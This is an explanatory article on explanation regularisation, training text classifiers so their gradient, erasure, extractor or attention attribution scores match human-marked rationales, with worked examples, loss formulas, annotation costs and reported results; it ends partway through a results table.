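# Training models to match human rationales: gradient, erasure and extractor methods when labelled data is scarce

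## What it means to train a model on its explanations

Explanation regularisation trains a text classifier on both the correct label of each example and the words in the example that ought to decide that label. Ordinary training uses only the labels and does not specify which words the model should rely on. Researchers have tried the method on sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), mostly hoping to need fewer labels or to keep the model from relying on misleading cues.

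A request to a voice assistant shows the parts. Chen, Jiang and Tu (2023), in *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*, take the sentence "add step to me to the 50 clásicos playlist". A classifier should sort it under the intent AddToPlaylist, one of seven intents in SNIPS, a public collection of such requests. They give each word two numbers:

| Word | Attribution score | Gold rationale |
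|---|---|---|
| add | 0.7 | 1 |
| step | 0.3 | 0 |
| to | 0.1 | 0 |
| me | 0.1 | 0 |
| to | 0.1 | 0 |
| the | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 0 |
| clásicos | 0.1 | 0 |
| playlist | 0.6 | 1 |

The right-hand column shows the gold rationale, which is the set of input tokens that a person, or a rule a person wrote, marked as decisive for the correct label. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. The column beside it shows attribution scores. Each score is an interpretation method's estimate of how much one input token contributed to the model's prediction, so two methods can return different scores for the same model and the same request.

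Highlighted tokens are one kind of explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes them from natural language explanations, which are free text, and from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. For the playlist request, a written explanation might be "the user wants a song put on an existing playlist", while in a chain of thought the model might first identify "step to me" as the song. Some papers also use "rationale" for written explanations. In *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) call rationales extractive when the text comes from the input and abstractive when it is newly written.

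Only extractive rationales fit the training method described here, because it compares the human mark on each token with the model's score for that token, and a written justification has no marks to compare. Extractive rationales are less expressive, however, since a list of zeros and ones cannot show that "add" points to this intent only because "playlist" follows. Sun describes the same limitation for token scores, using a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters in the claim because it recurs in the evidence.

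### Plausible scores and faithful scores

Plausibility is how well attribution scores agree with human rationales, and faithfulness is how well they reflect what the model actually used. The scores in the table are fairly plausible, since "add" and "playlist" score highest, but we can't tell from the table whether they are faithful. If the classifier had learned that requests containing a number are playlist requests, the 0.0 on "50" would be badly wrong, but the scores would look just as plausible.

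Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) with faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They show how easily this happens with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who see the highlights make better decisions, because a sensible-looking explanation signals a correct answer, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

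Researchers usually test highlights by changing the input and measuring how the prediction changes, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the highlights convincing. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, uses two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the highlighted tokens are deleted, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept.

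### The combined loss

Training on rationales adds one term to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + α·L_int

L_task is the task loss, the ordinary training loss on labels. L_int is the attribution loss, which penalises disagreement between attribution scores and gold rationales. The coefficient α sets the weight of L_int, and setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. Some papers write λ for α and call L_int the explanation loss. People need to supply rationales only for training, since the model receives plain text at test time.

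The value of L_int depends on how it is defined. If it is the sum of squared differences between the two columns of numbers, the playlist request has a loss of 0.47, and "playlist" contributes the most (0.4² = 0.16). If it only requires every marked token to outscore every unmarked one, the loss is zero, because the lowest marked score (0.6) is above the highest unmarked score (0.3). So the same α can affect training strongly under one definition and not at all under another. Chen and colleagues searched for α between 0.001 and 20. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used 1,000 in most of its experiments because that brought its two loss terms to a similar size.

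The scores depend on the model's own parameters, so lowering L_int changes the model, but not necessarily in the intended way. Ross and colleagues assume that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing them to match domain knowledge should make the behaviour match it too. When the scores are not faithful, training can improve them without changing the behaviour.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) distinguishes guided from unguided interpretation methods. The guided method is the one whose scores the attribution loss trains, and any other method used to inspect the same model is unguided. Better agreement with human rationales under the guided method shows that the optimiser reduced the attribution loss. If agreement does not improve under the unguided methods, there is reason to suspect that the model still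 relies on the same tokens as before.

### Four ways to score a token

A gradient-based method scores a token by how fast the output changes as the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) changes slightly. This takes little extra compute, which Ross and colleagues estimate at roughly one more model evaluation per example.

An erasure-based method scores a token by how much the output changes when the token is removed or replaced. Deleting a token tends to leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, so Chen and colleagues replace it with another word.

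An extractor-based method trains a second model to identify which tokens the task model needs. This extractor learns to hide as much of the input as possible without affecting the prediction, and it goes out of date whenever the task model changes.

Attention weights make up a fourth family, which Chen and colleagues describe but leave out of their experiments. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns it. In a transformer such as BERT, the language model on which many of these studies run, every layer recomputes each token's vector as a mixture of all the tokens' vectors. The attention weights are the proportions of the mixture, so for any one token they sum to 1. BERT classifies a text from the vector of a special marker at its start, and the usual score aᵢ is the weight that this marker gives to token i, often averaged over the several parallel sets of weights ("heads") in a layer.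 With n tokens, a common attention loss is

L_int = (1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

where rᵢ is a target derived from the gold rationale. Because attention sums to 1, the zeros and ones need rescaling first. One option is to divide each mark by the number of marked tokens, which gives "add" and "playlist" a target of 0.5 each and every other word 0.

*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the softmax, which exponentiates each mark and then divides by the total. Its example is "I hate this movie" with "hate" marked. The softmax target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other words, where simple division would give 1 and 0. For a model that starts with an even 0.25 on every word, the loss is 0.017 against the softmax target and 0.188 against the simple-division target, so the penalty at the same α is about eleven times smaller with the softmax.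 The softmax target also becomes flatter as the text gets longer. In a 100-token review with one marked token, it is only 0.027 for that token and 0.010 for each of the rest, which trains the model to spread its attention almost evenly.

Attention can be trained to match human rationales in many ways. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compare last-layer attention directly with the rationale's zeros and ones, using binary cross-entropy, and add the result to the task loss without a coefficient. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, tries both averaging the attention from all tokens and using attention from the marker alone. Other groups train a few heads in every layer.

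All of these methods are subject to the same doubt about whether attention is faithful. DeYoung and colleagues point out that by the time a layer mixes its vectors, each vector already carries information from other tokens, so the weight at the position of "hate" doesn't measure attention to that word alone. Ferreira and colleagues show that, as a result, attention in the top layer can come to match the rationale while lower layers still draw on words outside it.

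### Why few labels leave the choice open

A small example shows what a rationale can add. Each film review in it has two words, a verdict and a genre. The verdict x₁ is 1 for "superb" and −1 for "dreadful", and the genre x₂ is 1 for "western" and −1 for "musical". A logistic classifier computes the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it to the probability that the review is positive, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Every training example is "superb western", x = (1, 1), with a positive label. The test review is "superb musical", x = (1, −1), which is also positive.

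| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Training logit | L_task | Test logit | Test probability of "positive" | L_int = w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.127 | −2 | 0.12 | 4 |

The task loss is the same in all three rows because only the sum of the weights matters in training. No number of additional "superb western" reviews, or "dreadful musical" reviews with negative labels, would separate them. Genre is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task itself. The test review is out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training data or, as in this case, follows different regularities.

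A rationale that marks the verdict breaks the tie. The gradient of the logit with respect to the genre is w₂, so an attribution loss that penalises the squared gradient on the unmarked word equals w₂². For any α above zero, the weights (2, 0) then have the lowest total loss of the three. Standard weight decay, which penalises w₁² + w₂², favours the even split instead, with penalties of 4, 2 and 4. Plain gradient descent from zero also ends at the even split, because both weights receive identical updates, so by default the model gives both labels equal probability on "superb musical".

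Labels could also separate the three settings if the training set included the right example. A single "superb musical" with a positive label has a task loss of 0.127, 0.693 and 2.127 under them. But a small training set may not include such a review. If these reviews make up 1% of the data, a random sample of 10 will contain none about nine times in ten, while a sample of 500 will contain none less than one time in a hundred. This is the main reason to use rationales in n-shot training, where the training set is a sample in which each label appears about n times. A 1-shot set for the seven SNIPS intents, for example, holds about seven requests. Rationales can also mislead the model. If the annotator had marked the genre, the explanation loss would have favoured (0, 2), the worst of the three settings.

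Ross and colleagues built a larger version of this situation with 5-by-5 images in four colours. Images in one class had four corners of the same colour and three different colours in the top middle. Images in the other class had neither property, so either rule classified them perfectly. Without a penalty on its gradients, the network learned the corner rule on every restart. Penalising its gradients at the corners made it switch to the other rule.

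They also measured how much the penalty reduced the need for data. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without any penalty. But a penalty on the corners alone lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large. They suggest this may be because the remaining rule is harder to learn. The experiment is a best case because the mask was exactly right for every image, and human marks on real sentences are rarely that exact.

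### From support vector machines to the 2023 comparison

The argument for training on rationales predates the neural methods. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which Gurrapu and colleagues count as the first use of rationales in language processing, described a credit assignment problem, in which many features of a document could be responsible for its label and finding the right ones takes a lot of data. Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. They deleted one highlighted phrase at a time from each film review and added a constraint that the classifier be less confident about the cut version than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Ten years later Ross and colleagues applied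 the idea to neural networks by penalising the gradients of inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant, and by 2022 several groups were training attention weights on rationales. Chen and colleagues then expressed gradient, erasure and extractor methods under a single objective and compared them on intent classification, natural language inference and slot filling, which labels the parts of a request, such as the name of a playlist. Their gains over ordinary training were generally largest where labels were fewest, though Herrewijnen and colleagues have since found that, for attention, randomly chosen tokens often help about as much as human rationales.

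## Getting gold rationales and deciding what to mark

The marks on "add" and "playlist" came from a keyword list that one annotator wrote in under 15 minutes. Highlighting every example separately takes much longer, but the marks can then be specific to each text. Either way, someone has to decide how many words to mark, what to do when annotators disagree, and how to turn the marks into numbers for a loss function.

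### Highlights from annotators

DeYoung and colleagues paid two English speakers $8.50 an hour to highlight film reviews. Each review took about five minutes and cost roughly 70 cents. At that rate, one pass over the 1,600 training reviews would take 133 hours and cost about $1,130. Experts cost more. Each clinical trial report took medical professionals 31 minutes to highlight and cost about $13.

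Short texts are quicker to annotate. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) timed crowd workers on 200 sentences from film reviews. Marking a rationale still took 110 seconds on average when the worker already had the correct label. Choosing a label took 141 seconds, and doing both took 263.

The instructions shape what annotators mark. e-SNLI contains about 550,000 sentence pairs with highlighted words. In each pair, the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In the contradiction between "children smiling and waving at camera" and "the kids are frowning", the marked words are "smiling" and "frowning". Annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradiction, but in neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A loss that pushes the attributions of unmarked tokens towards zero would therefore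 train the model to ignore the premise of every neutral pair, even though the label depends on it.

Some labels have no rationale. In *HateXplain* (2020), three annotators labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the normal posts have no highlights. Neutral sentiment raises the same problem, so *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) dropped the neutral class from a set of tweets.

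Existing annotations can sometimes serve as rationales without any new labelling. Kamp and colleagues took a dataset in which annotators had tagged names and turned it into the task of detecting whether a sentence mentions a person, using the tagged names as the rationales.

### Keyword lists and patterns

For the SNIPS intents, Chen and colleagues used these keywords, shown here in alphabetical order:

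| Intent | Keywords |
|---|---|
| AddToPlaylist | add, album, list, playlist |
| BookRestaurant | book, reservation, reservations, restaurant |
| GetWeather | cold, forecast, freezing, hot, warm, weather |
| PlayMusic | hear, music, play, song |
| RateBook | book, give, points, rate, rating, star, stars |
| SearchCreativeWork | called, find, show |
| SearchScreeningEvent | cinema, cinemas, film, films, find, movie, movies, show, theatres |

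A program looks up the request's label and marks the keywords for that intent. "Book" is therefore marked as decisive both for reserving a table and for rating a novel. "Find" and "show" are keywords for both search intents, so marking them does little to separate the two. A request such as "will it rain in Paris" gets no marks. The annotator drew the keyword list from all 13,084 training requests, so gains measured with only a handful of labelled requests may partly reflect information from the rest.

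In less than 30 minutes, Chen and colleagues wrote 28 regular expressions (search patterns for text) for slot filling. One pattern marks "out of" when it appears between a digit from 0 to 5 and a 6, as in "rate the current essay 2 out of 6". It leaves the numbers unmarked, presumably because the surrounding words identify a rating whatever its value. For weather conditions, the patterns mark the value itself, such as "windy" or "snowstorm".

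At 110 seconds per rationale, 15 minutes would be enough to highlight about eight sentences. The keyword list covers thousands of requests, but only because the intent is usually clear from a few words.

### How many examples need rationales?

Joshi and colleagues compared the two approaches on sentiment classification. They trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains snippets from film reviews, and tested on SST and three other review collections. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a gradient-based method, averaged over three runs.

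| Rationales in training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| All examples, one rationale each | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| All examples, from sentiment lexicons | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| 5% of examples, chosen at random | 94.4 | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| 15%, chosen at random | 94.5 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| 50%, chosen at random | 93.5 | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
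| 5%, chosen by low attribution scores | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |

The lexicons, two general lists of sentiment words, did about as well as separate rationales for each sentence. But annotators had only rated the sentiment of phrases in SST, and an algorithm then picked out the smallest phrases that explained the ratings, so the result is weak evidence of how lexicons compare with careful highlighting. The lexicons also did worse on sentences built from templates to test particular abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors. Only one of the lexicon-trained models had a lower average failure rate on these sentences than a model trained the ordinary way.

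Adding more rationales did not steadily improve results. Randomly choosing 5% of the examples gave better results on the other collections than choosing 15% or 50%, though the results for long film reviews varied by several points between runs, so the order of the three may be chance. Which examples were annotated mattered more than how many. In the last row, Joshi and colleagues first trained a model without rationales. They then averaged each sentence's highest attribution scores and annotated the 5% of sentences with the lowest averages, where the model relied on no word in particular. This came to about 350 sentences, or some 11 hours of work. Picking the sentences on which the model was least confident was risky, since SST accuracy fell to 87.1% when 50% were chosen this way.

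Joshi and colleagues also tested whether annotators' time would be better spent on labels. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, adding 16 rationales, which take half an hour to collect, gave similar accuracy on the unseen collections to adding 615 new labels, which take 24 hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of rationales, because small batches of new labels made the model slightly worse before larger ones improved it. They suspect this happened because their workers judged differently from the original annotators.

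The advantage also disappeared on contrast sets, where people edit a review slightly to change its meaning and the model must get every version right. Half an hour of annotating rationales raised the success rate from 71.8% to 72.2%, well within the variation between runs, while 48 hours of labelling raised it to 77.1%. Rationales seem to be the better use of annotation time when only minutes or a few hours are available. Annotating them for the seven or so requests in a 1-shot SNIPS set would take about 13 minutes.

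### Scores from a larger language model

A larger model can supply word scores. These are not gold rationales, since no person marked the words or wrote a rule for marking them, but the attribution loss can use them in the same way.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) notes that, for requests to set an alarm, existing methods give high scores to "set" and "alarm", which also occur in questions about existing alarms. A small model that learns to rely on those words may confuse the two intents even more. The paper proposes showing the larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all the possible labels. A program then removes random words from the request, records the probability p of the correct label each time, and converts it to z = −1/ln p. A linear regression of z on which words were present gives each word its score. The conversion puts most weight on high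 probabilities, since z is 1.4 at p = 0.5 and 9.5 at p = 0.9.

The final target combines these scores with two others. One comes from LIME, an older method that also removes words and fits a linear model. The other comes from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, computed on a small model after ordinary training. With five examples per intent, the combination raised the accuracy of the small model, RoBERTa, on all three datasets:

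| Target for the attribution loss | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| Small model's own integrated gradients | 77.0 | 79.1 | 89.6 |
| Combined scores | 79.1 | 78.6 | 89.7 |

The second row uses no knowledge from the larger model, yet its gain is nearly as large as the combination's on Clinc150 and larger on Banking77. The combination helped more on test requests with misleading keywords, reaching 70.6% accuracy on HWU64, against 65.8% for integrated gradients alone. However, the new scoring method had also selected those keywords, which may favour models trained on its scores.

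Language models may also mark different words from people. For *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) collected word-level rationales for about 17,000 posts in Hindi, Telugu and English, and compensated their annotators with 150 hours of free GPU time. They then asked three models from 2024 to list the hateful words. The models' agreement with the annotators, measured by an F1 score that is 1 when the two sets of words match exactly, ranged from 0.35 to 0.52. In one Hindi post, which said that dogs were allowed to bark, the models found "dogs" but missed "bark", which is also an insult in that context. Current models may well do better. Rehman and colleagues didn't use the words listed by the language model for training, and only added them to the explanations shown to users.

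### From marks to a training target

A rationale can be sufficient to justify the label without including all the evidence. In the film reviews, the original annotators marked about 9% of the words. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the evidence in 50 reviews, 19% of the words were marked. Perhaps half the evidence in the original data is therefore labelled zero, and a loss that pushes down the score of every unmarked token trains the model to ignore it. A ranking loss penalises missing marks less because it only requires marked tokens to score higher than unmarked ones.

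Annotators mark words but the model scores tokens, so the marks have to be transferred. Kamp and colleagues copy each word's mark to its characters, split the text into tokens, and give each token the mark of its characters. Suppose the marked words are "add" and "playlist", and the tokeniser splits "playlist" into "play" and "list". All three tokens get a 1, so dividing by the number of marked tokens would give "playlist" two thirds of the attention target and "add" one third. Giving each word half, and splitting the half for "playlist" between its two tokens, keeps the words equal. Accented letters, as in "clásicos", can misalign the marks and tokens because some tokenisers represent them with extra characters.

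Rescaling the marks is not the only way to train attention that sums to 1. Rehman and colleagues keep the zeros and ones and use

L_int = −Σᵢ rᵢ · ln aᵢ

where rᵢ is the mark and aᵢ the attention on word i. The loss is lowest when the marked words share all the attention equally, just as with rescaled marks. But a text with three marked words counts three times as much as it would if each mark were a third. Dividing the loss by the number of marks removes the difference.

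An example without marks adds nothing to this loss. Dividing by the number of marks would mean dividing by zero, and a softmax would give every word the same target. Squared differences on gradient scores would penalize the model for relying on any word. It is usually safer to leave these examples out of L_int.

### Combining several annotators

Suppose three people highlight words in "I hate this movie". One marks "hate", another "hate" and "movie", and the last "hate this movie". The intersection of their marks is "hate" and the union is "hate this movie". Kamp and colleagues tried both kinds of rationale on *HateXplain*, using them to train attention in four models. They report the F1 score with rationales divided by the F1 score without them, so 1.22 means a 22% improvement. Multiplying each ratio by its baseline gives the F1 scores in the last two columns.

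| Model | Ratio, union | Ratio, intersection | F1, union | F1, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pythia | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

They conclude from the ratios that disputed words help, and that several people's views are better than one strict annotator's. The F1 scores make this less convincing. ModernBERT's baseline scored 0.50 in the union comparison and 0.55 in the other, although the baseline uses no rationales, so the two scores should differ only by chance. The union's larger gains seem to come in good part from weaker baselines.

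The union still has a practical advantage, since an intersection can be empty. Another option is to label each word with the proportion of annotators who marked it, which would be 1 for "hate", 2/3 for "movie" and 1/3 for "this". Chen and colleagues note that their framework extends easily to such graded marks.

### Why sufficiency is a poor guide

Sufficiency seems to offer a way to test, before training, whether a set of rationales will help. It is the drop in the label's probability when the model sees only the rationale, so lower is supposed to be better. Suppose a classifier gives AddToPlaylist a probability of 0.90 for the full request and 0.85 for "add playlist" alone. The sufficiency score is 0.05, so the two words are almost enough. If "add playlist" alone got 0.30, the score would be 0.60.

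Kamp and colleagues expected rationales with low scores to help most in training. Across six datasets, the correlation for BERT was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.33), and it was weak or absent for the other models. The pattern was reversed among individual examples. For most models, those with the highest scores were classified correctly more often than those with the lowest. This is partly because a score above 0.5 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, which makes the prediction right. With two labels, a score below −0.5 likewise means the prediction is wrong.

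The score also depends on what the model has already learned. A classifier that treats any number as a sign of a playlist request might give "add playlist" a low probability of being one, so the rationale would score poorly even though it marks the words the classifier should learn to use. If the classifier already relied on "add" and "playlist", the rationale would score very well but teach it little.

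### Whose rationales?

Annotators often disagree, especially about offensive language. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports that *HateXplain*'s annotators reached an agreement of 0.42 on labels and 0.49 on rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two experts who annotated Brazilian Instagram comments reached 0.75 on labels and 0.62 on rationales.

Some of this is error. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts from *HateXplain* on which a model and the official label disagreed, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They did not review posts where the model and label agreed, so these figures don't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Rehman and colleagues gave their annotators more guidance and had them mark the posts again, which raised agreement from 61–80% to above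 0.8 on a chance-corrected scale. More guidance can remove real differences of opinion as well as mistakes.

Those differences can depend on annotators' demographic group. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, recruited Black, Latino and white annotators in two age groups, under 36 and over 37. Each of the six groups annotated the same 1,243 examples of sentiment analysis and commonsense questions. Annotators chose their own label and then marked the words that supported it, whereas most rationale datasets are made by giving annotators the correct label and asking them to justify it. The researchers compared rationales only where the labels agreed, and the groups still differed systematically in the words they marked.

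The attribution scores of 16 language models agreed best with older and white annotators, and larger models did not agree better with people overall. None of these models had been trained on rationales. An attribution loss could strengthen this kind of bias if most annotators came from one group, and a test set marked by the same people would show only that agreement had improved. Recording who marked each example lets researchers measure agreement separately for each group.

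## Using a gradient-based loss

BERT receives each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The gradient of an output J with respect to that vector is another 768 numbers, each the rate at which J changes as the corresponding input number increases. An attribution loss needs a single score per token, so we must choose which output to differentiate and how to combine the 768 rates.

Adding the rates keeps their sign, although positive and negative rates can cancel. Adding their absolute values measures how sensitive J is to the token, but not the direction of the effect. Input-times-gradient multiplies each rate by its input number before adding, which estimates how much J would fall if the whole vector shrank to zero. Joshi and colleagues chose this method because it takes only one backward pass, which finds gradients by working back through the layers from the output.

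### Penalising words outside the rationale

For one example, Ross and colleagues write their penalty on irrelevant features as

L_int = Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log ŷ_k)²

where A_d is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_k is the predicted probability of class k. To use it with gold rationales, set A_d to 1 for all 768 numbers of every unmarked token.

The inner sum covers all the classes, not just the correct one. With two classes it is log p + log(1 − p), whose derivative with respect to the logit is 1 − 2p. In the two-word film classifier, where w₂ is the weight on the genre, the penalty on the genre is therefore

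L_int = (w₂(1 − 2p))²

All three weight settings give "superb western" a logit of 2, so p is 0.881 and (1 − 2p)² is 0.58. The penalty is 0 for (2, 0), 0.58 for (1, 1) and 2.32 for (0, 2). It ranks the three settings in the same order as the squared gradient of the logit.

Ross and colleagues considered raising the gradients of relevant features instead. They decided against it because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

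They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty reached 55% accuracy on the test images, compared with 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients inside the squares removed this difference.

Two practical findings also apply to text. In the colour-image experiment, the network needed about 1,000 annotated images to switch rules, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. When few examples have rationales, it therefore makes sense to put some in each batch. Ross and colleagues also advise against choosing α by validation accuracy, since the validation set may contain the same shortcut as the training set, so they match the sizes of the two loss terms instead. An α that was off by a factor of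 ten made little difference, but a much larger one left the network guessing at random.

### What happens in one training step

1. The model reads the text and computes the class probabilities and L_task.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of J with respect to every token's vector.
3. The program turns the gradients into scores and compares them with the gold rationale to get L_int.
4. A second backward pass computes how L_task + α·L_int changes with each model parameter.
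5. The optimiser updates the parameters.

The second backward pass has to go through both the model and the first backward pass. In the film classifier, the gradient w₂(1 − 2p) depends on w₂ directly and on both weights through p. In a deep network, the gradient is a long product of weights and activation slopes, so changing almost any parameter changes it. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this technique, double backpropagation, to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun, who used it to make networks less sensitive to all their inputs.

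Suppose the film classifier starts with weights (1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. L_task falls at a rate of 0.119 as either weight increases, while L_int rises at a rate of 0.320 with w₁ and 1.480 with w₂. With α = 0.1, the step changes the weights to (1.009, 0.997), which raises the verdict's weight and lowers the genre's, as intended. With α = 1, the weights become (0.980, 0.864). The verdict's weight also falls because making the prediction less certain reduces the penalty too. This effect on w₁ shrinks as w₂ approaches zero.

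### Time and memory

An ordinary training step for a network with N layers of weights takes about 3N matrix multiplications, N in the forward pass and 2N in the backward pass. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) counts 9N − 5 when the loss penalises gradients with respect to the parameters. Penalising input gradients takes fewer, because the first backward pass can skip the parameter gradients. That leaves N multiplications forward and N back, and differentiating each of these takes two more, so the total is 6N. The step should therefore take about twice as long as usual.

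Memory use also grows, because the program must keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass until the second has finished. *Chainer* (2019), which describes a deep learning framework, warns that a naive implementation can create circular references that keep memory occupied unnecessarily. In PyTorch, the usual way to get the gradients is `torch.autograd.grad` with `create_graph=True`. Without that setting, PyTorch treats the gradients as constants, so L_int still appears in the training log but has no effect on the model, and there is no error message.

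The choice of J also affects computation time. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, notes that penalising each class's gradient separately multiplies the time by the number of classes. Ross and colleagues avoid this by adding up the log-probabilities before differentiating. Etmann also shows that the penalty can jump in networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for any negative input. Averaging over a batch makes this less of a problem, and BERT uses a smoother activation.

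Finite differences can replace double backpropagation. The program moves the input slightly and measures how much the output changes, which takes two ordinary passes. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), this method was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on small image networks and 50% faster on larger ones. Those experiments penalised the whole gradient, but for rationales the program would move only the vectors of unmarked tokens.

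### Requiring marked words to have a positive gradient

Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, constrain the marked words instead. They argue that people can easily say which words support a label, but can rarely say that a word is completely irrelevant. Their loss is

L_int = Σᵢ max(0, −rᵢ · Σⱼ ∂J/∂xᵢⱼ)

where rᵢ is 1 for a marked word and j runs over the numbers in its vector. A marked word adds to the loss only when its summed gradient is negative. Unmarked words are free to have any gradient.

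They tested it on detecting whether a sentence reports an event, using the words that name events as rationales, and on answering fill-in-the-blank questions. F1 rose from 71.3 to 73.0 on one event dataset and from 85.8 to 86.6 on the other. The gains on the two question datasets were 0.4 and 0.3.

In the film classifier, this loss doesn't distinguish between the three settings. If J is the logit, the gradient on the verdict is w₁, which is 2, 1 or 0. None of these is negative, so the loss is zero in all three settings, even the one where the classifier uses only the genre.

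The gradient can also have the wrong sign. For example, "dreadful musical" has the inputs (−1, −1) and a negative label. The logit for "negative" is −(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), so its gradient with respect to the verdict, x₁, is −w₁. The best of the three classifiers, (2, 0), therefore gets a loss of 2 for relying on the right word. Its gradient is negative because increasing x₁ from −1 moves the word towards "superb", which makes a negative label less likely. Input-times-gradient gives (−1) × (−2) = 2, which correctly shows that "dreadful" supports the label.

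The results suggest that the sign means little in real models too. In models trained the ordinary way, between 48% and 62% of marked words had a positive summed gradient, not much better than chance. Yet those models clearly used the words, since deleting them reduced the share of positive examples that the models recognised by 15% to 60%. After training with the loss, at least 98% of marked words had a positive gradient on all four datasets. The models' reliance on those words, measured by the effect of deleting them, grew much less, from 32.6% to 40.9% on the event dataset with the largest change and from 60.4% to 61.8% on one of the question datasets.

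### Losses for imperfect keyword lists

In *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) designed losses for rationales that come from word lists. Such rationales miss some evidence and include words that don't matter in the sentence at hand. In one film review, a sentiment lexicon marked "painful" and "riveting" but missed "but", "rewarded" and "accomplished". An expert scored the importance of "riveting" at 0.9 and of "painful" at 0.1.

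They take the L1 norm gᵢ of each word's gradient and divide it by the total for the sentence:

sᵢ = gᵢ / Σⱼ gⱼ

The result is the word's share of the model's total sensitivity. They compare three losses, each summed over the k marked words:

- **Base loss:** Σ (sᵢ − 1/k)². Every marked word should have an equal share, leaving nothing for the rest.
- **Gate loss:** B · Σ (sᵢ − 1)², where B is randomly 1 or 0. The probability that B is 1 is one minus the marked words' combined share, so the loss applies less often as that share grows.
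- **Order loss:** Σ min(sᵢ/m − 1, 0)², where m is the largest share of any unmarked word. The loss is zero once every marked word scores at least as high as every unmarked one.

The table applies them to the playlist request and to the three film classifiers. The playlist request's attribution scores are treated as gradient norms. The gate loss is an average over the random value of B.

| Loss | Playlist request | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
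|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.095 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gate | 0.448 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Add" and "playlist" together have 57% of the total in the playlist request. The base loss keeps pushing them towards 50% each, taking credit away from every other word. The order loss leaves the request alone. (In code, m needs a small constant added to it, since it is zero for the weights (2, 0).)

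The order loss penalises a shortcut only when it outranks the marked words, so it also does not change the (1, 1) film classifier. Ordinary training already produces these equal weights, so adding the order loss would not fix the prediction for "superb musical".

Huang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, which detects short word patterns, and averaged the results over five runs:

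| Training | SST accuracy | Event detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.7 | 69.8 |
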